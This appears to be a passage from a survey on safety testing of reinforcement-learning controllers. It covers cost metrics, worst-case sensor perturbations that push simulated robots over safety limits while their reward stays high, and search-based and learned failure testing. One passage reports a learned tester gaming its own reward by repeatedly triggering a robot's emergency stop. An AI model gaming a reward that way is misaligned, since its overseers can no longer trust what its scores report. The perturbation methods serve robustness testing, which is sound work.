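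Ji and colleagues also score the final reward and cost, using 10 evaluation runs, and their results tables have no cost rate. A chart in their paper sorts training episodes into bands from "strongly safe" to "strongly unsafe". It shows the oscillation that a cost rate hides, but readers cannot work out the number of violations from it.

In *GUARD*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2023) report all three measures. They set the target cost to zero and divide each algorithm's results by those of TRPO, a standard algorithm that ignores constraints. A relative cost rate of 0.5 therefore means half TRPO's cost per step, which may still be high if TRPO is unsafe most of the time.

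The cost rate is especially informative for two of the methods that Zhao and colleagues tested, because it includes violations during training that a score for the finished policy would leave out. These methods correct unsafe actions before the robot carries them out, but both run unconstrained for the first third of training to collect data about costs. If TRPO violates the constraint at a steady rate, this phase alone gives them a relative cost rate of about a third, even if they never violate it again.

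### Sensor errors that leave the reward intact

Liu and colleagues use two quantities to describe what a sensor error does to a finished policy. If ν is the rule that turns true states into false observations, and π∘ν is the policy π acting on those observations, they are:

rise in cost = C(π∘ν) − C(π)

change in reward = R(π∘ν) − R(π)

Liu and colleagues take an attacker's point of view and call the first "effectiveness" and the second "stealthiness". The controller's owner wants the rise in cost to be near zero, but whether a given rise is tolerable depends on the policy's starting cost and the budget. With a budget of 2, a rise of 1 keeps a policy that starts at 0.5 within budget but pushes one that starts at 1.5 over it.

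They trained simulated robots on two tasks. In "Run", the robot earns reward for moving fast between two boundaries, and it incurs a cost for crossing them or exceeding a speed limit. In "Circle", it earns reward for circling but has to stay inside a zone smaller than the circle. They then added small sensor errors chosen to do harm. Three of the results were:

| Task | Reward without and with errors | Cost without and with errors | Rise in cost | Change in reward |
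| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Car, Run | 560.9 → 625.1 | 0.2 → 184.1 | +183.9 | +64.3 |
| Drone, Run | 346.1 → 339.6 | 0.0 → 79.0 | +79.0 | −6.5 |
| Drone, Circle | 706.9 → 153.2 | 4.6 → 24.1 | +19.6 | −553.8 |

The third failure is easy to notice because the drone had almost stopped doing its job, but the first two are much harder to spot. An operator usually watches how well the machine performs its task, which is what the reward measures, and the designers deliberately kept safety out of the reward. The car's reward even rises with the violations, because driving faster earns more and also breaks the speed limit, so an alarm for falling performance would not have gone off. Liu and colleagues call an error stealthy only if the reward doesn't fall at all. That excludes the drone's "Run" result, but few operators would react to a drop of 2%.

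An unexpected rise in reward can also be a warning. Liu and colleagues point out that any policy that earns more reward than the best permitted policy must break the constraint. To use this, an operator needs to know roughly how much reward a safe policy can earn. Monitoring the constraint directly is more reliable, but only with a sensor separate from the controller's, because a faulty sensor can hide the violation, as it did for the hovering drone.

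### Two learners compared

Suppose learner A violates its constraint 500 times in training and never afterwards. Learner B violates it 50 times in training and then once in every episode of use. Each violation lasts one step. After n episodes of use, A's total is 500 and B's is 50 + n, so the totals are equal at n = 450.

| Episodes of use | Total for A | Total for B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 500 | 50 |
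| 100 | 500 | 150 |
| 450 | 500 | 500 |
| 10,000 | 500 | 10,050 |

If the controller has to learn on a real drone, B does less harm over a job of 100 flights, but A does less harm over years of flying. If all the training takes place in a simulator, A is better from the first flight, because its 500 training violations damage nothing. A is also better if a manufacturer installs copies of the controller in 1,000 drones, because B's total violations pass A's before all of them have flown once.

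A violation in training may also do some harm, but less than a violation in use. If it does w times as much harm, the totals are equal at n = 450w. In a test hall with a safety net, w might be 0.1, and A is then the better choice after 45 episodes.

Ray and colleagues' ranking rule can favour either learner, depending on the cost budget. Suppose A and B trained equally long and earn the same reward. With a budget of 0, B's final policy fails, so A ranks higher. With a budget of 1, both policies pass, and B ranks higher because its cost rate is lower. Neither ranking depends on how many episodes the controller will be used for.

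## What do worst-case sensor errors reveal that random noise misses?

Random sensor noise mostly cancels out before it can move the machine. To find out how much harm errors of a given size could do, a tester has to choose them deliberately. Liu and colleagues chose errors that made their simulated car break its limits while its reward rose.

### A false reading and an unchanged machine

At each step, the tester replaces the true state s with a false one, ν(s), under a single restriction:

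|ν(s) − s| ≤ ε for every sensor reading

The false reading affects only the policy's choice of action. Within the restriction, the tester can use any rule to choose false readings, including one that depends on the true state. Liu and colleagues prove that some fixed rule, with one false reading for each true state, produces at least as much expected cost as any randomised rule.

The hovering drone from the earlier sections shows why the choice of errors matters. It hovers at 1.0 m, must stay above 0.9 m, and reads its speed exactly. A height reading that is too high always makes the drone fly lower, and the effect fades without reversing. The worst sequence of errors is therefore a constant error of the largest allowed size, so the drone's margin of 0.10 m applies to every sequence of height errors, not only constant ones.

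If the tester instead drew each error at random between −ε and ε, ε would have to reach about 0.58 m before the drone crossed the limit in even one ten-second flight in thirty. Testing with random noise alone would make the margin look almost six times as large as it is.

The gap between the effects of worst-case and random errors grows with the number of sensors. If the commanded thrust depends equally on 20 readings, errors of size ε in the worst directions have 20 times the effect of a single error of that size. Random errors partly cancel, so their typical effect is only about 2.6 times that of the single error.

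A neural network's harmful inputs may also lie in small regions that random tests never reach. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested 25 policies on a grid with obstacles, for 500 episodes each. No policy collided with anything in roughly 120,000 actions. A formal search of the input space still found, for every policy, inputs that would make it move into an obstacle.

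### Maximum cost and maximum reward

Liu and colleagues propose two ways to choose the errors. As before, π∘ν is the policy acting on false observations, C is the expected total cost and R is the expected total reward.

- Maximum-cost perturbation: choose ν to maximise C(π∘ν).
- Maximum-reward perturbation: choose ν to maximise R(π∘ν).

It is impossible to try every possible ν, so both are approximated with critics, which are learned estimates of the total reward or cost that will follow a given action in a given state. At each step, the attacker searches for the false reading within ε that leads the policy to the action with the highest estimate. The result is inexact partly because the critic's estimates are based on all later readings being correct.

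The first objective is the obvious one for a safety test. The second, increasing reward, looks odd because the learner is already trained to do that.

### Why extra reward breaks the budget

Let π* be the policy with the highest reward among all policies within the cost budget. Any policy that earns more reward than π* must therefore be over budget. Liu and colleagues call such policies tempting.

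π*∘ν is a policy, since it turns true states into actions. If the false readings raise its reward above that of π*, it is a tempting policy, and its expected cost must exceed the budget. A tester can therefore cause violations by choosing false readings that raise the reward, without knowing the constraint.

But the argument holds only if the errors are large enough to raise the reward and a tempting policy exists. Some tasks have no tempting policy. For example, if a drone earns the most reward by hovering at 2 m and its floor is at 1 m, the best policy overall is already safe. The proof also applies only to the best policy within the budget. A trained policy usually falls somewhat short of that, so false readings could in principle raise its reward a little without breaking the constraint.

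### Why the best policy uses its whole budget

A car has a cost budget of 5 per episode and two policies. The slow policy earns a reward of 560 at no cost, and the fast one earns 625 at a cost of 184. If the car chooses at random at the start of each episode, driving fast with probability 5/184 (about 2.7%), its expected cost is exactly 5 and its expected reward is about 561.8. This mixture is within the budget and earns more than the slow policy, so the slow policy is not optimal.

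The same trick improves any policy whose expected cost is below the budget, as long as a tempting policy exists. An optimal policy must therefore have an expected cost equal to the budget, so any error that adds cost pushes it over the budget. Liu and colleagues note that the coin is rarely necessary in practice, because some policy of intermediate speed usually has an expected cost equal to the budget. With the coin, the cost matches the budget only on average, since about 97% of episodes cost nothing and the rest cost 184.

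This doesn't fully explain their experiments. They trained with a cost limit of 5, but without sensor errors their car had an average cost of 0.16 on the "Run" task and their drone had a cost of 0, so these policies were well below the limit.

They were probably close to the edge of the safe set instead. The cost in this task is flat, so a car just below the speed limit has the same cost as a parked one and earns far more reward, which gives the learner no incentive to stay well below the limit. The results fit this explanation. The car's reward, mainly the distance covered, rose by only 11% under the maximum-reward perturbation, but the car was pushed over a limit for most of the episode. If speeding caused the violations, the car's normal speed was at most about 11% below the limit.

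### A bound on the harm from one false reading

Liu and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the damage. Suppose the tester falsifies the reading in one state s, and the policy receives correct readings from then on. The expected discounted cost from s onwards then satisfies:

rise in cost ≤ 2·L·ε·(p·C + γ·C/(1−γ))

The symbols are:

- L measures how sharply the policy reacts to its input. If two readings differ by x, the total variation distance between the resulting action probabilities is at most L·x. (That distance is half the sum of the differences in probability. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap.)
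- ε is the largest allowed error.
- p is the highest probability, over all possible actions in s, that the next state is unsafe.
- C is the largest cost that a single step can have.
- γ is the discount factor.

A false reading changes the action probabilities by at most 2Lε in total. Whatever the action, the expected cost of the next transition is at most p·C. Each later step costs at most C, so the discounted cost of all later steps is at most γ·C/(1−γ). Multiplying the change in probability by the largest possible total cost gives the bound.

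With L = 1, ε = 0.05, p = 0, C = 1 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 0.1 × 99 = 9.9. The highest discounted cost that any policy could have is 100, so one false reading can use up at most about a tenth of that. (The factor of 2 is not necessary. Costs are never negative, and a slightly more careful argument gives 4.95.)

A policy that responds more gently to its sensors is therefore harder to disturb, and halving either L or ε halves the bound. Liu and colleagues also read the term with p as a reason to keep a safe distance from unsafe states. That is good advice, but the bound barely depends on p. Raising p from 0 to 1 only moves the bound from 9.9 to 10, because the second term already assumes that every later step is unsafe. A designer therefore can't use the bound to work out how much a larger safety distance would help.

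L can also be much larger than 1. If the hovering drone's controller changes the thrust by 4 newtons per metre of height error and adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 newtons to its commands, its L is about 16. The bound for ε = 0.05 m is then about 158, which is more than the maximum possible cost. Without action noise, no finite L exists, because two different fixed actions have a total variation distance of 1 however similar the readings are.

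For false readings at every step, Liu and colleagues prove a second bound:

C(π∘ν) ≤ d + 2·L·ε·C·(1/(1−γ) + 4·γ·L·ε/(1−γ)²)·(p + γ/(1−γ))

Here d is the budget, C on the right is still the largest cost of one step, and p is now the highest such probability in any state. With the same numbers as before, the bound allows a cost of about 20,600 above the budget, though the most that can occur is 100. The allowed excess falls below 100 only when ε is under about 0.0025, a twentieth of the error used for the car. The bound does show that the cost approaches the budget as the errors shrink to zero, but a designer has to run a test to find out what happens at a realistic error size.

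### Results for ordinarily trained policies

Liu and colleagues tested cars, drones and four-legged "ants" on the "Run" and "Circle" tasks. For each task, they trained five policies with different seeds and no sensor errors. They used PPO-Lagrangian, a common algorithm that adjusts a penalty for violations until the policy keeps them within a set limit. They then ran each policy for 50 episodes under each kind of sensor error, using the same simulator seeds each time so that only the errors differed.

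The table gives the average cost per episode. "Random" means errors drawn uniformly within ε. MAD (maximum action difference) is an older method that picks the false reading to change the policy's action the most.

| Task | ε | No errors | Random | MAD | Maximum-cost | Maximum-reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Car, Run | 0.05 | 0.16 | 16.7 | 0.04 | 184.0 | 184.1 |
| Drone, Run | 0.025 | 0.0 | 20.5 | 48.3 | 79.0 | 78.8 |
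| Ant, Run | 0.025 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 7.1 | 65.6 | 120.7 |
| Car, Circle | 0.05 | 1.3 | 29.6 | 4.9 | 38.6 | 89.2 |
| Drone, Circle | 0.025 | 4.6 | 14.3 | 42.0 | 24.1 | 20.0 |
| Ant, Circle | 0.025 | 4.5 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 67.4 | 80.6 |

The car's cost on "Run" reached 184 in a 200-step episode, and its reward rose as described earlier. The two chosen perturbations had nearly the same effect on this task because driving faster increases both reward and cost.

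The ants are the clearest case of a failure that random noise misses. Under random errors, both ants stayed within the cost limit of 5, so a tester who used only random noise would have passed them. Under maximum-reward errors of the same size, their costs were about 121 and 81. On the other four tasks, random noise did push the cost well over the limit, but it could badly understate the problem's size, by a factor of eleven for the car on "Run".

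The table also shows that the search did not find the true worst case. On three tasks, the maximum-reward errors caused clearly more cost than the errors meant to maximize cost, and MAD also caused more on the drone's "Circle" task. The figures are therefore lower bounds on the cost that errors of this size can cause. Liu and colleagues suspect that the outcome depends heavily on each critic's quality. That seems plausible, because a policy that rarely breaks its constraint gives the cost critic few examples of cost to learn from, whereas it receives reward at every step.

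Other learning algorithms had the same weakness to different degrees. Liu and colleagues repeated the car's "Run" task with FOCOPS, CVPO and SAC-Lagrangian, the last in four settings. All the resulting policies had an average cost below 0.5 without errors. Under the maximum-cost perturbation, the two kinds of policy with the highest normal rewards, PPO-Lagrangian (561) and one setting of SAC-Lagrangian (545), reached costs of 184 and 168. The others, with rewards between 435 and 530, reached costs between 23 and 90. This is what we would expect if the fastest cars drove closest to the limit, but the algorithms differ in more than speed, so the comparison can't establish the cause.

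### Why the largest change of action is often harmless

MAD comes from research on ordinary reinforcement learning, where perturbations are meant to lower the reward. It looks for the false reading that changes the policy's action probabilities the most from those under the true reading, regardless of the direction of the change. For a car just below its speed limit, MAD treats hard braking and hard acceleration as equally large changes, even though braking is safe.

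On the car's "Run" task, MAD slowed the car down, which reduced the reward from 561 to 501 and the cost from 0.16 to 0.04. On "Circle", it led to a lower cost than random noise did, which fits the earlier explanation that a robot performing badly may stay away from danger.

Liu and colleagues found the same with a perturbation chosen to minimise reward. On the four tasks where they report it, the average cost was no higher than without errors. A robustness test using this perturbation would show a large loss of performance but no loss of safety, even for policies that errors chosen to maximise reward can push far over their safety limits.

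Timing matters too, because even a large wrong action does little harm when the robot is far from any limit. Liu and colleagues therefore tried a version of MAD that adds errors only in states where the cost critic predicts high cost. This raised the car's cost on "Circle" from 4.9 to 21.9 but lowered the drone's cost on "Run" from 48.3 to 1.8.

On the drones, MAD caused more than twice as much cost as random noise in "Run" and had the strongest effect of any method in "Circle". This may be because a car survives a large wrong command, whereas a drone can tip over and drift out of its zone whichever way the command was wrong. MAD's failure on cars is therefore not enough reason to leave it out of testing.

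### Tests without access to the controller

The maximum-cost and maximum-reward perturbations require access to the policy's network and its critics, and someone who buys a finished controller may have neither. In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) asked whether a tester without this access can still do better than random noise.

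The tester had 20 recorded episodes of the controller behaving safely, and a simulator of the same task that returned the task reward but no safety costs. During the test, the tester could read the current observation and add an error to it. The tester had no access to the network, the critics or the safety limits, and could not try out inputs on the controller beforehand.

They tested one policy in each of five environments, for 50 episodes at each of three error sizes. Four of the environments were car and drone tasks from Gronauer's Bullet-Safety-Gym, with policies that Liu and colleagues had released. The fifth was a road map in the driving simulator MetaDrive, where the cost is the number of steps above 10 km/h.

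| Environment | Range of ε | Cost without errors | Cost at the smallest ε | Cost at the largest ε |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Car, Circle | 0.05–0.20 | 1.14 | 80.6 | 124.8 |
| Car, Run | 0.05–0.20 | 0.10 | 1.9 | 256.6 |
| Drone, Circle | 0.01–0.05 | 0.16 | 27.2 | 54.8 |
| Drone, Run | 0.05–0.20 | 0.00 | 8.7 | 256.1 |
| MetaDrive | 0.003–0.007 | 0.01 | 7.7 | 11.9 |

Bullet episodes last up to 300 steps, so a cost of 256 means that about 85% of the steps were unsafe. MetaDrive episodes last up to 1,001 steps, so a cost of 12 there represents a far smaller share of the steps. The return on MetaDrive stayed between 247 and 256, close to its normal value of 256.5, so here too the reward was a poor indicator of unsafe behavior.

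In 12 of the 15 combinations of environment and error size, the chosen errors caused more cost than every random baseline. In 7 of those 12, they also caused more cost than both the maximum-cost and maximum-reward perturbations, even though those use the controller's own critics. This is further evidence that the critic-based searches do not find the worst case.

Random noise raised the cost as much or more in the other three combinations: the car's "Run" task at ε = 0.05, and the drone's "Run" task at 0.05 and 0.10. On the drone at 0.10, the chosen errors gave a cost of 65.6, while uniform random noise gave 128.8 in a separate set of 20 episodes. The car's result at 0.05 also shows that relying on this kind of test alone is risky. The chosen errors raised the cost only to 1.9, whereas Liu and colleagues, with full access, had reached 184 on the same task at the same ε.

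The figure of 12 out of 15 could be partly luck, because it comes from one policy per environment. Fan and colleagues also ran a wider comparison on the Bullet tasks, with 11 pairs of independently trained policies and three error sizes for each pair. The chosen errors beat random noise in only 19 of 33 cases when the method used recordings of the tested policy itself, and in 25 of 33 when it used recordings of a different safe policy for the same task. The method evidently works without recordings of the controller being tested, but its advantage over random noise is less dependable than the main result suggests.

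Their results for policies trained with FOCOPS on the car's "Run" task support the explanation based on distance from the limit. These policies drove more slowly, earning a reward of 721 to 794, compared with 853 for a faster policy. They had no violations at ε of 0.05 and 0.10, even when the search used the policy's own network. At an ε of 0.20, their cost was between 29 and 68, compared with 257 for the faster policy.

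On the drone's "Circle" task, early endings distorted the total cost. As ε rose from 0.01 to 0.20, the share of unsafe steps rose from 9% to 26%, and the share of episodes that ended early from 4% to 94%. Above ε = 0.05, the total cost per episode fell because the flights were shorter.

### Real sensors do not choose their errors

A worn height sensor has no information about the policy or its critics, so it is unlikely to produce the exact sequence of errors that a search found. A designer might reasonably ask why that sequence should count against a controller.

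The shape of the allowed errors is also artificial. Chen, Liu and Katz (2026), in *Beyond L∞-Norm Sets*, object to using the same ε for every sensor and state. They took a policy for a simulated one-legged hopper, which normally earns a reward of about 3,548, and added a constant error of 0.4 to one reading at a time. The reward was 3,584 when the error was added to the torso's angle, but 415 when it was added to the torso's rate of turn. An ε that is realistic for one sensor can therefore be far too large or too small for another. They also argue that a robot about to fall is more sensitive to sensor errors than a stable one, and propose error limits that vary with both sensor and state.

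Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TCRL*, object that earlier tests treated each step separately, while real observation errors are often linked from one step to the next. The true worst case over all error sequences within ε already covers slow drifts and constant offsets, but a search that picks the most harmful error one step at a time can miss them. The objection therefore applies to the search method rather than to the worst case itself.

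The main reply to the objection is that a worst-case test measures how much sensor error a policy can tolerate, not how likely an accident is. *Certifying Safety in Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Perturbation Attacks* (2022) describes deliberate interference as "exceedingly rare" but still looks for the largest ε at which a policy remains safe. A policy that is safe under the true worst case is safe under every error within ε, regardless of how the errors are distributed or linked over time. Passing a random-noise test doesn't show this, because a policy that copes with random sensor noise can still fail on errors constructed to mislead it, as *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out.

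The reply is weaker when a policy fails. The cost of 184 on the car's "Run" task shows that harmful errors of that size exist, but not that any real sensor would produce them. The cost of 16.7 under random noise doesn't predict the cost in real use either, unless the car's real sensors have independent, uniform errors.

If the maker of the hovering drone's height sensor can guarantee that the error never exceeds 5 cm, the drone will stay above its limit however the errors vary, so the designer doesn't need a model of the noise. If the error can reach 15 cm, the drone may drop below the limit. How often it does depends on whether the errors are constant or independent, as in the earlier comparison, so the designer would have to measure how the sensor fails.

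## Can a test search for failures, or prove that there are none?

Even with perfect sensors, a policy can fail when it starts in a position or meets an obstacle that it handles badly. If such situations are rare, a tester who only runs ordinary episodes may wait a long time for the first failure.

### Why random runs are slow

Suppose a policy fails in one episode out of 10,000, so p = 0.0001. The chance of seeing at least one failure in n independent episodes is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is only 63% after 10,000 episodes. To raise it to c, the tester needs:

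n = log(1 − c) / log(1 − p)

For c = 0.95, that is about 30,000 episodes. At ten seconds each, they take 83 hours on a real drone, or four to eight hours in the simulator by Yuan and colleagues. Testing for a failure rate of one in a million takes a hundred times as long.

Trained policies reach failure rates this low. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained simulated humanoids to stand without falling. After 300,000 training episodes, a typical one fell once in about 110,000 episodes, so testing would need more episodes than training did to have a 95% chance of seeing a fall.

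A tester who knows which starting positions are hard can find failures in fewer episodes. Suppose that 1% of starting positions are hard, and that the policy fails in 1% of episodes from those and never from the others. Its overall failure rate is again 1 in 10,000, but a tester who uses only the hard starts needs about 300 episodes instead of 30,000.

### Starting close to the edge

Tappler, Cano Córdoba and colleagues (2022), in *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning*, find hard starts by searching the task itself, without looking at the policy:

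1. A search program tries one action after another and follows each as far as it goes. When it reaches an unsafe state, it backs up and tries something else. The first sequence that completes the task becomes the reference path.
2. The points on this path where the program had to back out of a dead end are the boundary states. The system can still be saved there, but at least one action may lead to a state from which it can't.
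3. The tester replays the reference path up to a boundary state and then hands control to the policy for a fixed number of steps. If the system becomes unsafe, the test fails.
4. The tester repeats each test and records how often it fails, since the system and the policy may both behave randomly.

The falling drone in the first section reaches the boundary state after nine steps of zero thrust, when full thrust can still barely prevent a violation. Starting a test one step later would be pointless because every policy would fail.

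Tappler and colleagues also start tests a few steps before or after each boundary state on the path. In another variant, they go back k steps and try every sequence of k actions before the policy takes over. With five possible actions and k = 3, this gives 125 tests per boundary state.

The search has to repeat each action, because the same action can have different results. The number of repeats comes from the formula above: to see an outcome of probability 0.1 with 90% confidence takes 22. For an outcome of probability 0.0001 and 95% confidence, the program would have to repeat every action about 30,000 times in every state it visits, so the method suits tasks in which rare chance events don't matter much. Tappler and colleagues applied it to a set of agents that had learned to play the video game *Super Mario Bros.*

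A failed boundary test shows that a policy can't recover from a dangerous state, but not that it would ever reach one. For example, a fully trained hovering policy may never cut its thrust for nine steps in a row. The test is more relevant to a policy that is still learning, because exploration can put the drone in states that the policy alone would avoid.

### Learning from earlier failures

Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network to predict how likely a policy is to fail from a given starting position. A good policy fails too rarely to provide examples, so they used records from the policy's training, when weaker versions failed more often. Each record contained the episode's starting position, how far training had progressed, and whether the episode ended in failure. To test the final policy, they drew many starting positions, ran the policy from the one with the highest predicted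 risk, and repeated this until the policy failed.

On the humanoid, this took a median of 33 episodes, compared with 110,000 for random testing. On a simulated driving task, where failure meant hitting a wall, it took 5 instead of 1,000. Rerunning the humanoid from the positions that had led to falls in training took a median of about 10,000 episodes, so most of the gain came from generalising to new positions.

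A search that concentrates on hard starts can't report its raw failure rate as the policy's failure rate. Uesato and colleagues correct for this by weighting each result:

weight = natural probability of the start / probability of the start in the test

In the example where 1% of starts are hard, a test that uses only hard starts weights each result by 0.01. Three failures in 300 episodes then give an estimated failure rate of 3/300 × 0.01 = 0.0001, which is correct. But if the policy also fails from some of the supposedly easy starts, the estimate is too low. The test must therefore include some chance of selecting every start from which the policy could fail.

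The method depends on the final policy failing in ways related to how its earlier versions failed. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) partly supports this assumption. It used up to 100,000 test cases per agent and found that failures clustered in similar regions, even for agents trained with different algorithms on the same task. It also found scattered failures outside the regions that seemed dangerous from the task itself.

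*A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) combines a fault predictor with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly keeps the best candidates and recombines them. The method, STARLA, has five steps:

1. Run the policy from random starts and record the episodes.
2. Train a predictor to estimate, from the kinds of state an episode passes through, how likely it is to contain a fault. The examples come from these runs and from the policy's training, with later training episodes more likely to be included.
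3. Score each episode by its reward, its predicted probability of a fault, and how narrowly the policy preferred its chosen actions to the next best ones. Low reward, high fault probability and narrow preferences all count as promising.
4. Make new episodes by joining the beginning of one to the end of another at a matching state, or by changing a single step.
5. Keep the most promising episodes and repeat until the scores pass set thresholds or the generations run out.

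Unsafe episodes can earn high rewards, so the search doesn't rely on reward alone. Situations where the policy only slightly favors one action over another are useful because a small change can alter which one it takes.

STARLA's budget is the number of episodes executed, and its predictor can score an episode without running it. But a spliced episode is only a guess about what the policy would do, so the tester has to run it before counting a fault. Zolfagharian (2024), in *Safety and Reliability of DRL Agents Through Testing and Safety Monitoring*, compared STARLA with random testing on two small problems, the cart-pole and a car that has to rock its way up a hill, and concluded that STARLA was effective. The method needs a finite set of actions, so it doesn't apply directly to a drone with continuous thrust.

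*DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses more of the training log. Its network learns from every recorded step how the system moves and how the agent acts. It then generates imagined episodes from a proposed start and estimates how likely they are to end in failure. The simulator runs only the starts with the highest estimated chance of failure, 50 per method in the paper's experiments. The table gives the average number of new failures, excluding exact repeats of failures already in the training log.

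| Task | What counts as failure | DreamTest | Best rival predictor | Random testing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parking | collision, or not parking | 14.5 | 11.2 | 0.5 |
| Humanoid | fall | 21.5 | 17.6 | at most 4.0 |
| DonkeyCar (driving by camera) | leaving the road | 12.2 | 6.8 | at most 0.7 |

These results are for the best search algorithm on each task, and the lead over the best rival on the humanoid could be due to chance. The choice of algorithm mattered a great deal. When Xu and colleagues used a genetic search on DonkeyCar, about 37 of the 50 runs failed, but 33 of those failures exactly repeated known crashes.

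### Testers that learn

The tester can also be a reinforcement learner, rewarded for pushing the controller towards failure. Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden (2020), in *Training Adversarial Agents to Exploit Weaknesses in Deep Control Policies*, trained one to drive the leading car on a simulated motorway. The policy under test drove the car behind, with a target gap of two seconds. The tester earned more reward as the gap shrank. To keep its driving plausible, it couldn't alter the other car's sensor readings, and its acceleration had to stay between −6 and 2 m/s².

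Kuutti and colleagues tested two policies, one trained by imitating examples and one by reinforcement learning. The table shows the average number of collisions per training run of the tester. Each run lasted 2,500 episodes of up to five minutes.

| Speed range of the leading car | Imitation policy | Reinforcement learning policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 17–30 m/s | 486.6 | 0 |
| 12–30 m/s | 799.6 | 0 |
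| 17–35 m/s | 315.2 | 1.2 |
| 12–35 m/s | 644.0 | 2.0 |

Over all 100,000 episodes, or more than 8,000 simulated hours, the imitation policy collided 11,227 times and the other policy 16 times. Neither policy had collided in earlier ten-hour tests with hand-designed manoeuvres. The imitation policy had even looked safer in those tests, because it never came closer than 24 m to the leading car, while the other came within 8 m.

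The collisions also showed that the imitation policy kept accelerating to close any gap longer than two seconds, even if the car in front was already braking hard.

The comparison with the hand-designed tests is not quite fair, though. Against the imitation policy, the learned tester needed between 245 and 1,031 episodes on average to cause its first collision, or roughly 20 to 86 hours of driving, so ten hours would usually not have been enough for it either. To show that learning made the tester more efficient, Kuutti and colleagues would have needed to test random manoeuvres for the same 8,000 hours.

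Huck, Kaiser and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing*, made that kind of comparison on a simulated factory robot. The tester controlled a virtual worker's walking speed and direction and tried to cause a collision. The robot used a conventional controller, not a learned one, and in some set-ups a laser scanner stopped it when somebody came too close. Walking into a stationary robot, or running into a moving one from behind, did not count. They ran 81 tests of up to 20,000 walks each and drew three lessons:

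- The learned tester usually caused more collisions than random walking did. Its better version won 24 of 27 comparisons.
- It tended to find the same kinds of collision repeatedly. Across nine set-ups, the better version found more kinds than random walking in four, fewer in one and the same number in the rest.
- It sometimes exploited its own reward. The first version earned a little at every step for being near the moving robot, so the worker learned to walk up to it, trigger an emergency stop, step away until the robot restarted, and do it all again.

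Huck and colleagues fixed the last problem by rewarding only the riskiest moment of each walk, which also cut computing time by 19% to 61%. Without the fix, a report of few collisions could have reflected how the tester searched more than how safe the robot was.

### Finding the smallest harmful sensor error

If any of these searches finds nothing, the policy may be safe or the search may be poor. An exact search can settle the matter in a limited setting. For a policy that chooses from a finite set of actions, it calculates the smallest sensor error that could cause a violation from a given start:

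1. The start is the root of a tree. Each branch is an action that the policy might take, and leads to the state that the simulator calculates for it.
2. For each action, a neural network verifier determines whether any sensor reading within a given distance of the true one would make the policy choose it. Repeating this with larger and smaller distances gives the smallest error that produces the action. The action that the policy would choose anyway needs no error.
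3. A path through the tree needs an error as large as the largest one along it.
4. The search always extends the path that needs the smallest error so far. It stops when a path reaches an unsafe state.

Suppose one path to a crash needs an error of 0.2% of the sensor's range at the first step and 0.9% at the second, while another needs 0.5% and then 0.6%. An attacker who takes the easiest step each time picks the first path and concludes that a crash needs 0.9%. The exact search also starts on the first path, but switches to the second when it finds that the next step needs 0.9%, and returns 0.6%.

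This is the margin defined earlier, for a fixed start and number of steps. The search would have found any unsafe path with a smaller error first, so every smaller error is harmless from this start, up to the precision of the search. If the tester stops early, the error size reached so far is still a proven lower bound on the margin.

The method's developers tried it on the cart-pole, a simulated moon lander, an aircraft collision-avoidance system and a task in which one aircraft rejoins another in formation. The collision-avoidance networks had learned by copying a lookup table, not by reinforcement learning. Errors of 0.63% of each variable's range were enough for collision avoidance, but the formation task needed at least 7.1%, a position error of just under 100 feet. The developers' summary that the errors needed are under 1% therefore doesn't hold for all their results.

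Errors at a single step were never enough to cause a violation. In collision avoidance and formation flying, most unsafe paths needed errors in more than three-quarters of their steps. This fits the earlier hovering-drone example, in which a persistent error did far more harm than brief ones.

The exact result also shows how much other searches miss. On the cart-pole, from starting states where the smallest harmful error was 1.6%, an adversary trained by reinforcement learning first succeeded at 1.65%. Two simpler attacks, which choose when to disturb the sensors, needed at least 13.2% and 14.7%. A tester who relied on either would have overestimated the margin by a factor of eight or nine.

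The guarantee covers only the chosen start. The developers added a second search that samples starts to look for the most vulnerable one, but this search carries no guarantee. The guarantee also requires the simulator to predict the next state correctly, so it does not apply to a machine that behaves differently from the simulator.

Computing time limits how long the paths can be. The cart-pole proofs cover 15 steps, or 0.3 seconds at the usual 50 steps a second. With two actions, a tree of that depth has about 33,000 paths. With the 16 action combinations of the formation task, it would have about 10¹⁸, although the search doesn't have to visit them all. The developers had simplified the formation controller, which originally used continuous commands, to get only 16 combinations. When they replayed the harmful errors on the original version, the aircraft came closer together but never collided.

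### Testing a policy while it is still learning

All these tests assume a policy that no longer changes. To apply them during learning, a tester can save a copy of the policy at intervals and test each copy as if it were finished.

Search reduces the number of episodes needed to test a controller as it learns. Suppose a drone trains for 5,000 episodes and the tester saves the policy every 100 episodes, which gives 50 versions. Running 30,000 random episodes on each version would take 1.5 million episodes, 300 times as many as the training. Running 50 chosen tests on each would take 2,500.

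The versions are easiest to compare if they are all run on the same tests. Boundary states are convenient for this because they don't depend on the policy. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that most methods generate tests using the policy under test, so it is unclear whether the tests are useful for other policies. Its method runs candidate tests on several policies that behave differently and keeps the tests that many of the policies fail but at least one can solve.

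A result for one version may not hold for the next. Xu and colleagues took starts from the training logs, where some version of the agent had passed or failed, and reran them with the final agent:

| Task | Starts rerun | Failed in training, passed at the end | Passed in training, failed at the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parking | 4,547 | 71 | 20 |
| Humanoid | 10,658 | 439 | 406 |
| DonkeyCar | 5,162 | 227 | 291 |

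Only 2% of the parking results changed, but failures were rare, and more than half of the recorded ones no longer occurred. On the humanoid, more than half of the final agent's failures came from starts that an earlier version had passed. Some of these changes may be due to chance, because outcomes are partly random and each result comes from a single run. Still, a tester can't drop a test just because an earlier version passed it.

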